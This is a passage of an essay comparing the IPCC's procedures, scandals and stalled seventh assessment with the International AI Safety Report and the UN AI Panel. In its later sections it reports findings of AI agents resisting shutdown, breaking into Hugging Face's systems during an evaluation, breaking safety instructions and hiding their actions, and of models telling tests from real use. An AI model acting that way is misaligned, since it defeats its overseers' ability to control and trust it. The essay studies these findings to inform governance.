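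The 2021 sentence expresses more certainty but claims less, since it doesn't say that humans caused *most* of the warming. Elsewhere, the same report gives a best estimate that humans caused about 1.07 °C of warming between the late 19th century and the 2010s, with a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3 °C. Total warming over that period was about 1.06 °C. The human share can exceed 100% if natural factors would have cooled the planet slightly. The IPCC's 2007 report applied "unequivocal" to the warming itself, not, as Harvey and Schonhardt write, to human causation.

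### How the IPCC lost authority and repaired it

The first serious attack was over the evidence behind "discernible". After the Madrid meeting Benjamin Santer, the climate scientist who led the chapter on detecting human influence, revised it to answer late comments and match the approved summary. In June 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that he had never seen a more disturbing corruption of peer review. He listed deleted sentences that had expressed doubt. The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for oil, coal and car companies, had already been making the same accusation.

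Santer and some forty colleagues replied that they had followed the rules, that no one had ordered the changes, and that the chapter still discussed its uncertainties at length. The largest deletion was a concluding summary, which no other chapter had. The American Meteorological Society backed him publicly. Paul Edwards and Stephen Schneider, who later examined the episode, agreed that he had broken no rule, but they thought the rules were unclear about when review ended and who checked the authors' responses. (Schneider was a climate scientist himself and had long worked with the IPCC.)

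Seitz was wrong about the corruption, but he had found a gap in the procedures. The IPCC closed it in 1999, when it adopted new procedures in San José, Costa Rica. These created the role of review editor and limited what authors may change after governments accept a chapter. Apart from small corrections, authors may make only the changes needed for consistency with the summary. They can still adjust a chapter to match a summary that politicians have negotiated, which looks backwards, but they must already have agreed that the summary is accurate.

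In the IPCC's 2007 assessment, Working Group II wrongly wrote that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. It had taken the claim from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had taken it from a magazine article based on an interview with one glaciologist. Many of these glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and could not melt so fast. Some reviewers had asked for better support for the claim, but Working Group II did not deal with their questions properly. Georg Kaser, an Austrian glaciologist, said he had warned colleagues in 2006, too late for them to act. He was an author for Working Group I, whose report did not include the claim. Governments could not catch the mistake during line-by-line approval because the sentence was not in the summary.

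The IPCC handled the discovery badly. Late in 2009 its chair, Rajendra Pachauri, called an Indian government paper that found less dramatic melting "voodoo science", and in January 2010 the panel had to express regret. In November 2009, someone had published thousands of emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. Opponents presented the emails as proof of fraud, and the two stories merged in the press. IISD, a sustainable development institute, reported at the time that the panel had answered that no such assessment could be completely free of errors. A Dutch government agency then checked the regional findings of the same 2007 report and found more small mistakes, but none that undermined the main conclusions.

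In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by the world's science academies, for an independent review. Its committee, chaired by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported that August that the process had been successful overall but needed reform. It recommended an executive committee to act between plenary sessions, a conflict-of-interest policy, shorter terms for senior officials and firmer oversight by review editors. It also criticised Working Group II's use of the terms for uncertainty, because the group had sometimes claimed high confidence in statements that had little evidence behind them or were too vague to disprove.

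The Panel adopted many of these proposals over the next two years. The IPCC (2011) changed its review and approval rules in Kampala, Uganda, and it completed the reforms in Geneva in June 2012 with decisions on governance, conflicts of interest and communications. The rules now include a protocol for handling possible errors and a procedure for using sources that no journal has reviewed. The IPCC's next two assessments had no scandal comparable to the one over the glaciers, and governments continued to treat its reports as the standard account of the science. This is only indirect evidence that the reforms worked, since the authors would have been more careful after 2010 even without new rules.

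### Whether seeking agreement hides the worst cases

Some scientists who have worked on IPCC reports think that the procedure makes the danger look smaller than it is. *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), by Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues, makes this case using the example of sea level. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, but the range left out any future acceleration in the flow of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, because the models of the time couldn't represent it. Satellites were already showing that some glaciers there had sped up. The upper figure was also lower than the 88 cm in the previous assessment, so a casual reader would have thought that the outlook had improved.

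Oppenheimer and his colleagues concluded that groups trying to agree concentrate on what they can quantify and neglect the rest. They wanted assessors to give extreme possibilities as much attention as central estimates, and to report disagreement between lines of evidence instead of averaging it away.

Susan Solomon, who co-chaired Working Group I, and several of its authors replied that the report had been open about all this. The summary for policymakers stated what the range excluded, gave an illustration of the extra rise that faster ice flow might cause, and warned that larger values were possible. On this view they had not reached a premature consensus, because they had said plainly that they could not quantify the risk. That is a fair account of the text, but newspapers and planners mostly quoted the 59 cm, as the IPCC could have foreseen.

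Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Oppenheimer extended this criticism in 2013. They compared several IPCC projections with later observations and found that scientists had underestimated changes more often than they had overestimated them, for example in sea level and the loss of Arctic sea ice. They called this "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it more to scientists' professional habits than to committees. Researchers value restraint, and one who wrongly predicts something alarming loses more standing than one who is too cautious. If this is right, a looser procedure would not solve the problem, because scientists would keep the same habits.

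The evidence that the IPCC tends to underestimate climate change is mixed. In 1990 it projected warming of about 0.3 °C per decade if emissions continued unchecked, but the planet warmed by about 0.2 °C per decade over the following years, partly because greenhouse gases increased less than assumed. The Himalayan error also overstated the danger. The underestimates seem to occur where the physics is hard to model, especially for ice, rather than reflect a general tendency to play down warming. Oppenheimer co-authored both papers, so their findings are not independent.

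Other critics think the panel exaggerates. John Christy, Alabama's state climatologist, told Inside Climate News that as a lead author he had witnessed "overwhelming bias" in who was chosen, and that the IPCC was designed to eliminate fossil fuels. His own appointment suggests that dissenters were not completely excluded, though one dissenter among many authors could do little about a real bias. Governments of oil-exporting countries also sit on the panel and have a strong incentive to catch exaggeration in a summary.

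The IPCC has since changed how it reports extremes. In 2021 it projected a likely sea level rise of up to about one metre by 2100 under very high emissions. It added that, because of deep uncertainty about ice sheets, it could not rule out a rise approaching two metres, an outcome it labelled low-confidence. A government planning a sea wall can use both numbers, and its authors didn't have to agree on a probability for the second. The same approach might suit AI risk, where experts disagree most about the worst cases.

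### The deadlock over the seventh assessment

Agreeing when to publish its reports used to be routine for the IPCC, but governments still haven't set a timetable for the seventh assessment, which began in July 2023. They have agreed only that the synthesis report will come out in 2029. In earlier assessments, they took between seven months and just under two years to agree a timetable, according to Carbon Brief's figures.

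The dispute concerns the global stocktake, a review of progress that countries carry out every five years under the Paris Agreement. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three working group reports finished in time for the second stocktake, which ends in late 2028 (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, arguing that a compressed schedule would leave developing countries too little time to review drafts, and that researchers there need a later deadline to publish their studies and have them included in the assessment. Saudi Arabia also argues that the IPCC does not exist to serve the stocktake.

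Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but that some of the comments about inclusion were legitimate. Both points seem right. Kenyan researchers face obstacles that British ones don't. But many of the countries with the fewest officials to read drafts are asking for the faster timetable, which makes the argument about capacity less convincing when Saudi Arabia or Russia makes it.

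The dispute has damaged the meetings. The Hangzhou session in February 2025 ran more than 30 hours over, and many small delegations had left before the final decisions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China*. At the next session, in Lima that October, governments failed to agree for the fourth time in a row.

The fifth failure came in Bangkok in March 2026. The secretariat had left the timetable off the provisional agenda because it expected no progress, and many poorer countries had decided not to come. Saudi Arabia, India and others had the item added on the first day, though some delegates had no authority from their governments to discuss it. The delegates could not agree even on how to prepare for the next discussion, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026) recounts. They also failed to approve the minutes of their three previous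 meetings, because European countries wanted the minutes to name who had said what and Saudi Arabia objected. They adopted a text on reviewing the IPCC's procedures, but some delegates thought the review was over and others thought it had just begun.

In October 2026, delegates meeting in Addis Ababa reduced seven possible timetables to four. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists them. Two would complete all three reports by the autumn of 2028, and two would leave at least one until 2029. The countries could not agree on one, and the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the meeting without a timetable or a budget. The secretariat may not spend the money it holds without an agreed budget, so the IPCC risked losing many of its activities at the end of the year. In November, scientists working on the reports published an open letter about the funding and the delays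 (Berwyn, 2026, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*).

The delegates met again online and agreed a partial budget for 2027 early on 4 December, but postponed the timetable talks again, to a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC announced that its work could continue, and Skea praised the constructive tone. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, co-chair of Working Group I, called the announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading". Skea himself described the budget as a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the outcome. More than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable electricity and internet would make an online meeting hard to join, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten of them managed to.

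Skea had said that publishing everything in time for the stocktake would require a decision by the end of 2026, so timely publication now looks very unlikely. The scientists have kept working, and lead authors from all three reports held their first joint meeting in Paris in December 2025. The delay comes from governments using their control over the schedule, not from scientific disagreement among the authors. The IPCC's principles allow a vote on procedural questions when consensus is impossible, but the Panel has kept to consensus, presumably because countries that lost a vote on the timetable might feel free to reject the reports.

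On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies and treaties, and *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists the IPCC among them. The IPCC has no formal procedure for leaving, because any member of the United Nations may take part. The American government had already stopped participating, and the Hangzhou session was the first it had missed since 1988. NASA also ended its contract for the office supporting Working Group III, which the American scientist Katherine Calvin co-chaired.

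The US withdrawal costs the IPCC money. The United States has provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). In 2024 it gave about $1.8 million, compared with $383,000 from Germany, the next largest donor. In 2025 the United States gave nothing. Other countries made up the difference when Trump cut the US contribution in 2017, and Sweden has promised to increase its payments by 150%. But the IPCC had been spending more than its income for several years before the withdrawal.

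American scientists are still writing chapters, and universities and charities are raising money for their travel. The US government has given up the control that Reagan administration officials wanted in 1988. Unless it reverses its decision, it will have no say when delegates go through the next summaries line by line.

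## Attempts to build an IPCC for AI

People have wanted an IPCC for AI since at least 2018, and two groups of experts now do similar work. Yoshua Bengio leads the group that has published the International AI Safety Report since 2024. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN AI Panel, which Bengio co-chairs. Both groups work much faster than the IPCC, and neither needs governments to approve its text. This protects them from the kind of obstruction that has stalled the IPCC's seventh assessment, but it also means no government has had to agree to their findings.

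### A panel that became a partnership

In December 2018, at a G7 conference on AI in Montreal, Canada and France announced plans for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. They took the name and the idea from the IPCC, and wanted experts from many countries to give governments a common understanding of the technology. The first Trump administration at first declined to join because its officials thought the panel would duplicate the work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and might lead to rules that slowed innovation. By the time the United States joined in 2020, the panel had become the Global Partnership on AI, with 15 founding members.

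The partnership's job had changed along with its name. Its working groups ran projects on subjects such as data governance and the future of work, but nobody asked them to assess the evidence on AI, which is the useful part of what the IPCC does for climate. In 2024 the members merged the partnership into the OECD's AI programme.

ChatGPT revived the original idea. In July 2023 Ho, Barnhart and colleagues published *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, which compared four bodies that governments might create. One was a Commission on Frontier AI, an intergovernmental body that would build expert consensus on the opportunities and risks of the most advanced systems. Ho and colleagues had the IPCC in mind as a model but expected the job to be harder for AI, because it is difficult to predict what future systems will be able to do and they feared that governments would politicise the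 work.

Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt called for an IPCC for AI in October 2023, two weeks before the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in England. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published a fuller version of the proposal with more signatories, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The signatories wanted independent experts to report regularly on what AI could do, what risks it posed and how soon those risks might arrive. Like the IPCC, the new body would do no research of its own and would leave policy to governments.

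Several of the proposers had a commercial interest in AI. Suleyman was running an AI start-up at the time, and an assessment that describes risks without recommending rules is about the mildest form of oversight a company could ask for. But a panel on AI would need information that only companies have, so support from some of them helps.

### The International AI Safety Report

The British government announced at the Bletchley summit, which it hosted, that Bengio would chair a report on the state of the science. The report would summarise the evidence on what advanced AI can do, its risks and possible ways to reduce them, without recommending policies. About 75 experts worked on the interim version, published in May 2024. Bommasani counts 96 who worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN nominated the panel that advised those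 experts.

The advisory panel comments on drafts of Bengio's report, but only he and his writers can block a sentence. They decide which comments to act on, and he has the last word. In the IPCC, authors can block false sentences, but governments can also block sentences that are true.

That is a lot of control for one person who has well-known views on the subject, and it would matter more if everyone involved shared them. In 2025 they did not. Thomas Dietterich, who had refused to answer the AI Impacts survey because he thought it slanted towards existential risk, contributed to the report. So did Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology. (Bommasani was also one of the contributors, which is worth knowing when he calls the report the best evidence synthesis available for AI policy.)

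Bengio's group uses sources that have not been peer-reviewed because so much of the evidence has not been. AI researchers usually post papers online months before a conference reviews them, and companies publish test results that will never go to a journal. Bommasani explains that the group selects sources for their originality, impact, and openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. This is sensible, but readers have to trust the group's judgement about each source, and the IPCC's mistake about the Himalayan glaciers came from a source that no journal had reviewed.

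Ireland's representative on the advisory panel, Ciarán Seoighe, dissented from the interim report. He worried that its language could make the outlook for humanity seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then pay less attention to the report. The published version noted his objection, which concerned the tone and not any particular finding, so readers could learn that he had objected and why. An IPCC delegate with the same complaint would have negotiated the wording until the delegates agreed on it.

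The 2025 edition separates what experts agree on from what they dispute. They agreed that AI's abilities had grown quickly, and that people already used it for scams, non-consensual sexual images, and child abuse material. They also agreed that AI systems of the time could not escape human control in any lasting way. They disagreed about how likely such an escape would become within several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it only modestly likely but serious enough to deserve attention.

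Sometimes the experts agreed on how to frame a question before they agreed on the answer. Bommasani gives the example of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Experts broadly accepted that the right thing to measure was "marginal" risk, the extra danger that an open model adds to what people could already do without it, but they still disagreed about how large that danger was. Such agreement is valuable because it helps researchers decide what to measure next.

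The 2026 edition came out in February, with more than 100 contributors and a narrower focus on the risks from the most capable systems. The United States did not back it. The report had more evidence than a year earlier that criminals were using AI in cyberattacks. It also reported that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes safety tests harder to trust. It still described experts as divided about loss of control, how fast AI would improve up to 2030, and its eventual effect on jobs.

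Neither edition gives a probability of catastrophe, so neither offers an AI equivalent of "97% of climate scientists." The omission was right, given how little the survey respondents agreed.

### The UN AI Panel

In 2024, a UN advisory body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended an international scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly created one on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss AI and hear the panel's findings. The panel writes an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and can publish shorter "thematic briefs" between reports. It may inform policy but not prescribe it, and the resolution excludes military uses of AI from its scope.

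The Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed 40 members, and in February 2026 the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, and its delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's authority. The other 74 UN members abstained or did not vote. Guterres said the panel would let all countries take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026).

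The panel starts with better geographic representation than the IPCC did. Eight of its 40 members are African nationals and only two are American, although several of the Africans work at universities in Europe or North America.

In July 2026, four months after its first meeting, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report. Its members warned that AI's abilities were improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. They wrote that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that some systems had broken their safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. They also discussed at length problems that rarely come up in arguments about extinction. In one example, machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides"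 in a sentence about a patient's treatment.

The report opens with a disclaimer that describes the text as "a broad consensus among its members", under which no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably they meant "unanimous"). Such disclaimers are common for expert groups and probably unavoidable with 40 people and four months. But outsiders cannot tell which sentences members disagreed with, or how many members disagreed with each.

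The panel was more specific about what it could not conclude. It listed these gaps among others:

- whether the time that AI saves on particular tasks will add up to faster growth for whole economies
- what AI will do to employment
- how far AI really helps people outside governments to make biological weapons
- whether existing rules and guidelines for AI work in practice

Its members easily found more than 40 types of guidelines and rules, but very little evidence about the effects. These are only examples, but omitting the likelihood of losing control of AI is odd, since experts disagree about that at least as much as about economic growth.

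The panel took up that subject in its first thematic brief, in September 2026. Over the summer, AI agents (systems that can plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. According to a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. More worryingly, it also concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents today.

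The panel did not predict a severe loss of control. It noted that some experts consider human extinction plausible while others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and that there is no reliable estimate of the likelihood. It also refused to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. Optimists and pessimists about AI could almost agree on this position. It is probably the closest thing to an official scientific consensus on the more serious risks of AI, although the panel released it as an "advance unedited version".

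The UN AI Panel and the International AI Safety Report overlap too much to count as independent sources. Besides Bengio, at least four members of the panel (Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf) contributed to the 2025 edition of the report, and the panel's preliminary report repeatedly cites the 2026 edition as evidence. Governments should give agreement between the two somewhat more weight than the view of either alone, but much less than they would give agreement between independent bodies.

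### How they differ from the IPCC

The architects of both bodies kept the IPCC's rule against recommending policies and its reliance on existing research. They changed most of the rest.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government approval | Governments approve the summary line by line | None, though governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts | None, though governments appoint the members |
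| Length of cycle | Six to seven years | About a year, with short updates between editions | A year, with thematic briefs between reports |
| Scope | Climate science, impacts and responses | Risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
| Sources | Mostly peer-reviewed, with a procedure for others | Any source the authors judge good enough | Journal articles, unreviewed papers, company documents, some press reports |
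| Conflicts of interest | Authors make confidential declarations, which a standing committee reviews | Company staff may comment on drafts, but the chair's team decides what to use | The panel had published no members' declarations by July 2026 |
| Dissent | Authors use fixed terms for uncertainty and describe differing views in the chapters | Authors describe where experts disagree, and noted one formal dissent in 2024 | Members declare a "broad consensus" without having to endorse every point |

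Of the features compared in the table, approval matters most for legitimacy. The UN AI Panel has weaker conflict-of-interest rules than the IPCC for no good reason, since declarations take too little time to delay its reports.

### Evidence that companies hold

Most of the measurements behind the IPCC's findings are open to outsiders, but much of the evidence about AI belongs to a few companies. These companies know what their unreleased models can do and how often their systems misbehave in use, and they decide how much of this to publish. Bommasani points out that researchers have very little information even about what people use general-purpose models for, although the NeurIPS conference received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025.

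The problem has grown as companies have begun to hold back their most powerful models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that leading developers now restrict models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds. Restriction may well be the safe choice, but it means that academics can't test the systems that worry people most. Most governments lack the expertise to test them even with access.

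In July 2026 five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden accused the panel of ignoring its own warning that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. The panel's claims about AI's abilities rested heavily on evidence from developers or from people close to them. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an estimate that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles every few months. This example is weak because the estimate comes from METR, which evaluates AI systems and does not build them. METR does depend on companies for early access to some models, though, and the general complaint is fair. The panel should have explained how it allows for the interests of the people supplying its evidence.

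Even with better access, specialists would still lack an agreed way to turn evidence about an AI system into an estimate of risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, explains that engineers assess a nuclear reactor by breaking a disaster into smaller failures, such as a stuck valve or a dead pump, and estimating the chance of each. This works when engineers can list most of the possible failures in advance, which nobody can do for a system that talks to millions of people and takes on whatever task they give it. The EU's code of practice for AI companies calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but there is no consensus on what the state of the art is.

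An AI panel can copy only some of the IPCC's vocabulary. IPCC authors can write "very likely" because they have physical models and long records to support a probability. If an AI panel used the same words about loss of control, it would imply a precision that its members don't have. The IPCC's confidence scale would suit AI better, since it doesn't require a probability for the outcome.

### Keeping up with the technology

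A seven-year assessment cycle is widely considered too slow for AI because capabilities are growing so quickly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites METR's estimate that the length of task leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If the trend holds, tasks would become three to eight times longer between annual reports, and more than a thousand times longer over six years even at the slower rate. An assessment on the IPCC's timetable would therefore describe systems no longer in use.

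Even an annual report can be too slow to keep up with AI. Bengio's group finished writing the 2025 International AI Safety Report in early December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that were well above those of earlier systems, and Bengio had to add a note about them at the front. The group then published two short updates in the autumn of 2025 to fill the gap before the next edition.

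Quick reports get less checking, since nobody can put a report through the IPCC's rounds of review in four months. Tony Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the UN AI Panel's thematic briefs face less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The briefs deal with the newest and most contested events, so the panel's least-checked work is also the most likely to be wrong. The panel could reduce this risk by revisiting each brief in the next annual report and openly correcting any errors. That report is due before the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

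### One process or several

Before the UN acted, some researchers doubted that a single body could be both fast and acceptable to everyone. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, a group led from Carnegie and Oxford University, proposed two separate assessments. The UN would run a broad and inclusive one, because almost every country is a member and poorer countries trust the UN more than a group of rich countries. Independent scientists would run a narrower one on the risks from the most advanced systems, without the delays of UN diplomacy.

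The world has ended up with roughly that arrangement, but the work of the two bodies overlaps. The UN AI Panel wrote its first brief about loss of control in a leading company's systems, a topic that belongs to the narrow assessment. The overlap could be wasteful, and it could be confusing if the two bodies disagreed. For now it has an advantage, because a finding about American AI companies carries more weight in Nairobi or Brasília when it comes from a panel that the General Assembly appointed.

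The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) also suggested how the UN could involve governments without giving them a veto. A committee of experts would write the annual report, and a council of government representatives could review it and add footnotes. Governments could therefore object publicly to a finding but not delete it. Saudi Arabia can hold up an IPCC summary for days over a phrase, and a right to add footnotes would have given it another way to object.

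The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* called for a government council and for committee members with no direct ties to industry or government. Working groups could include up to three experts with industry ties. The General Assembly adopted neither the government council nor the ban on industry ties.

Oweke is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. He describes a split over how much influence governments should have over the panel. The developing countries wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any such channel. Almost everyone wanted to protect the panel from technology companies, and governments also wanted to protect it from the UN, whose agencies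 compete for mandates and donors.

He sees a trade-off between independence and political legitimacy. Governments trust a body that listens to them, but scientists need to be free to publish findings that governments dislike. The IPCC's member countries set its rules for managing this trade-off, including those on conflicts of interest and the approval of reports. The resolution that created the UN AI Panel left out such rules because governments could not agree on them, so the panel's 40 members, who mostly meet online, have had to write their own.

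The last two years of climate diplomacy suggest that Oweke's trade-off is real, but that the IPCC gains less from its side of it than it used to. Line-by-line approval has not kept the United States in the IPCC, and control of the timetable lets a few countries delay reports past the point when others need them. A panel that governments can't block, like the UN AI Panel, is more useful to governments that want to listen but gives up influence over those that don't.

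Bommasani has a more basic objection, which is that no institution helps experts who disagree about AI to reach agreement. He thinks researchers produce plenty of evidence and the International AI Safety Report summarises it well, but the report can only describe a consensus that already exists. He thinks NeurIPS should take on the role of building one. Its 2024 meeting drew more than 16,000 people, and it has more standing among AI researchers than any summit of politicians.

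As a small first step, he suggests that NeurIPS appoint a standing working group, invite papers that try to settle disputed questions, hold debates, and survey its members before and after. The group would take on technical questions that are delaying policy, and leave alone broad ones such as whether to regulate AI. It could consider which tests of AI models are good enough for a law to require, and how to decide which models a law should cover. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training, and researchers still disagree about whether computing power is a good proxy for danger.

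He expects two objections from his colleagues, that policy is not a conference's business and that AI researchers are too divided. He answers that climate scientists also disagreed sharply before the IPCC, and that people who can't agree on an answer may still agree on how to find it. This is convincing for his chosen topics, where researchers can repeat tests and compare results, but it would be much less convincing for extinction, where they have no test to run.

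NeurIPS would also have trouble speaking for anyone but its own members. Computer scientists respect it, but most governments have never had a reason to care about it, and its ties to industry would make some of them warier. The proposal makes more sense as a source of agreed technical findings that Bengio's group or the UN AI Panel could then use. Bommasani wanted the International AI Safety Report to pass on the results of such work. He wrote his paper before the UN AI Panel existed, but the panel has not made the proposal obsolete, since 40 people drafting a report can agree with each other without changing the minds of thousands of other researchers.

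### Complaints about the UN AI Panel

Critics say the panel is too close to industry. Oweke counts four of the 40 members whose main job is at a big American technology company. According to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026), they include Joëlle Barral, a research director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a scientist at a Microsoft sustainability and health laboratory. A panel with nobody from industry would know less about how companies build these systems, and four people cannot outvote 36. But the critics are right that the public should be able to see members' financial interests, especially because members can own shares or take consulting fees without working for a company.

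Tucker and colleagues raise the same problem about money. The panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy that grew out of a technology fortune. It does not state how much each gave or on what conditions. They stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They want every member's interests published, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and pooled funding, so that no one can trace a particular report to a particular donor. (Dignum sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published the article has received money from Omidyar. The article and an editor's note disclose both facts, which is the kind of openness its authors were asking for.)

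The accusation became more pointed on 25 September 2026, four days after the panel released its brief on the OpenAI incident. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), published in the British newspaper Byline Times, reported that the newspaper's investigation had found close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose work the panel had assessed. It also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response. The brief was still critical, concluding that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that the training methods behind today's agents are themselves dangerous. Even so, the panel would have been better off disclosing these ties before a newspaper did.

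In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) also thinks the panel was too gentle, but he objects to how it defines AI. In 2019 the OECD described AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives", and in 2023 it dropped "human-defined". The UN AI Panel defines AI as machines that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning who builds them or sets their goals. Salvaggio thinks this makes AI look like a force of nature. He argues that chatbots flatter users because companies trained them to do so and then released them. He considers the IPCC a better example because its authors repeatedly remind readers that people cause global warming.

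The comparison is only partly fair. Whether humans were warming the planet was once an open scientific question, which the IPCC spent decades answering, whereas nobody doubts that companies make AI systems. Salvaggio is right that wording affects whom readers hold responsible, and the panel could fix the definition in a sentence. But a company can be fully responsible for a system and still be unable to predict what it will do. The panel is warning about that inability, which naming the company would not remove.

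Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, make a similar complaint about the September brief. They argue that OpenAI's agents did what anyone should expect of a system with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak safeguards. They see this as a reason to make companies pay for the damage, not to research the goals of machines. They add that liability is reason enough to act without contested claims about catastrophe. The panel did discuss liability, but it worried about how courts would establish causation and what would happen when losses were too large for one firm to cover. Both explanations can be true, since a company can be careless and also train agents that break instructions. Carelessness is much more dangerous when the agents do so.

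Critics are also divided over whether the panel hides disagreement. In July, Tucker and colleagues complained, correctly, that the preliminary report played down differences the panel had a mandate to document. The September brief did better on the most important question, stating outright that experts disagree about extinction and that nobody has a reliable estimate. The panel still has not told readers how its own members' views differ.

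Some supporters of free markets oppose any international panel on AI risk. They fear it is a first step towards international control, which would slow useful inventions and protect established firms from competitors. Vice President J.D. Vance told the 2025 AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Seven months later the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

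Defenders of the panel can reply that it has no power to regulate anyone. Its reports do not recommend policies, and the United Nations describes the Global Dialogue as neither a regulatory nor an enforcement body. But the panel's supporters plainly hope that governments will act on its findings. The web page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* quotes Guterres as saying, "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand." The better reply is that a government that wants light regulation also needs to know what AI systems can do. American opposition is still a serious problem for the panel. According to the panel, companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so many of the firms whose evidence it needs are based in a country whose government voted against appointing its members.

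## What signed statements show

An assessment takes months at best, and years on the IPCC's schedule. Scientists who want to be heard sooner can write and sign a short statement. If a scientific body adopts the statement, it follows its own rules, and members who disagree can try to amend the text or vote it down. If individuals sign, readers see only who signed. They don't know how many people the organisers asked, how many refused, or how many agreed with the statement but never heard about it. The signatures can therefore show that some experts hold a view, but not what share of experts do.

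### Academies and learned societies

The Royal Society's *The Science of Climate Change* is a joint statement from May 2001 by sixteen national science academies, including those of Britain, China, India and Brazil. The academies called the IPCC the world's most reliable source of information on climate change and urged governments to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty in which rich countries promised to cut emissions. The US National Academy of Sciences did not sign.

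It did sign in June 2005, when eleven academies addressed the leaders of the G8, a group of large economies, before a summit in Scotland. According to the Royal Society's *Global response to climate change* (2005), they asked the leaders to acknowledge that the threat was "clear and increasing" and to identify cost-effective steps to take at once. Every academy had to approve the wording, which took so long that they missed their planned May release.

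The Royal Society then put out a press release in which its president, Robert May, criticised American climate policy. The president of the National Academy of Sciences (2005) wrote to a senator that his academy had not seen the release beforehand, and that the release misdescribed both the joint statement and the academy's own 1992 report. He still stood by the joint statement, whose exact text his academy had agreed to.

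National academies are also few enough to check one by one. The scientist Peter Gleick, who has listed their joint statements, writes that none disputes that humans are changing the climate.

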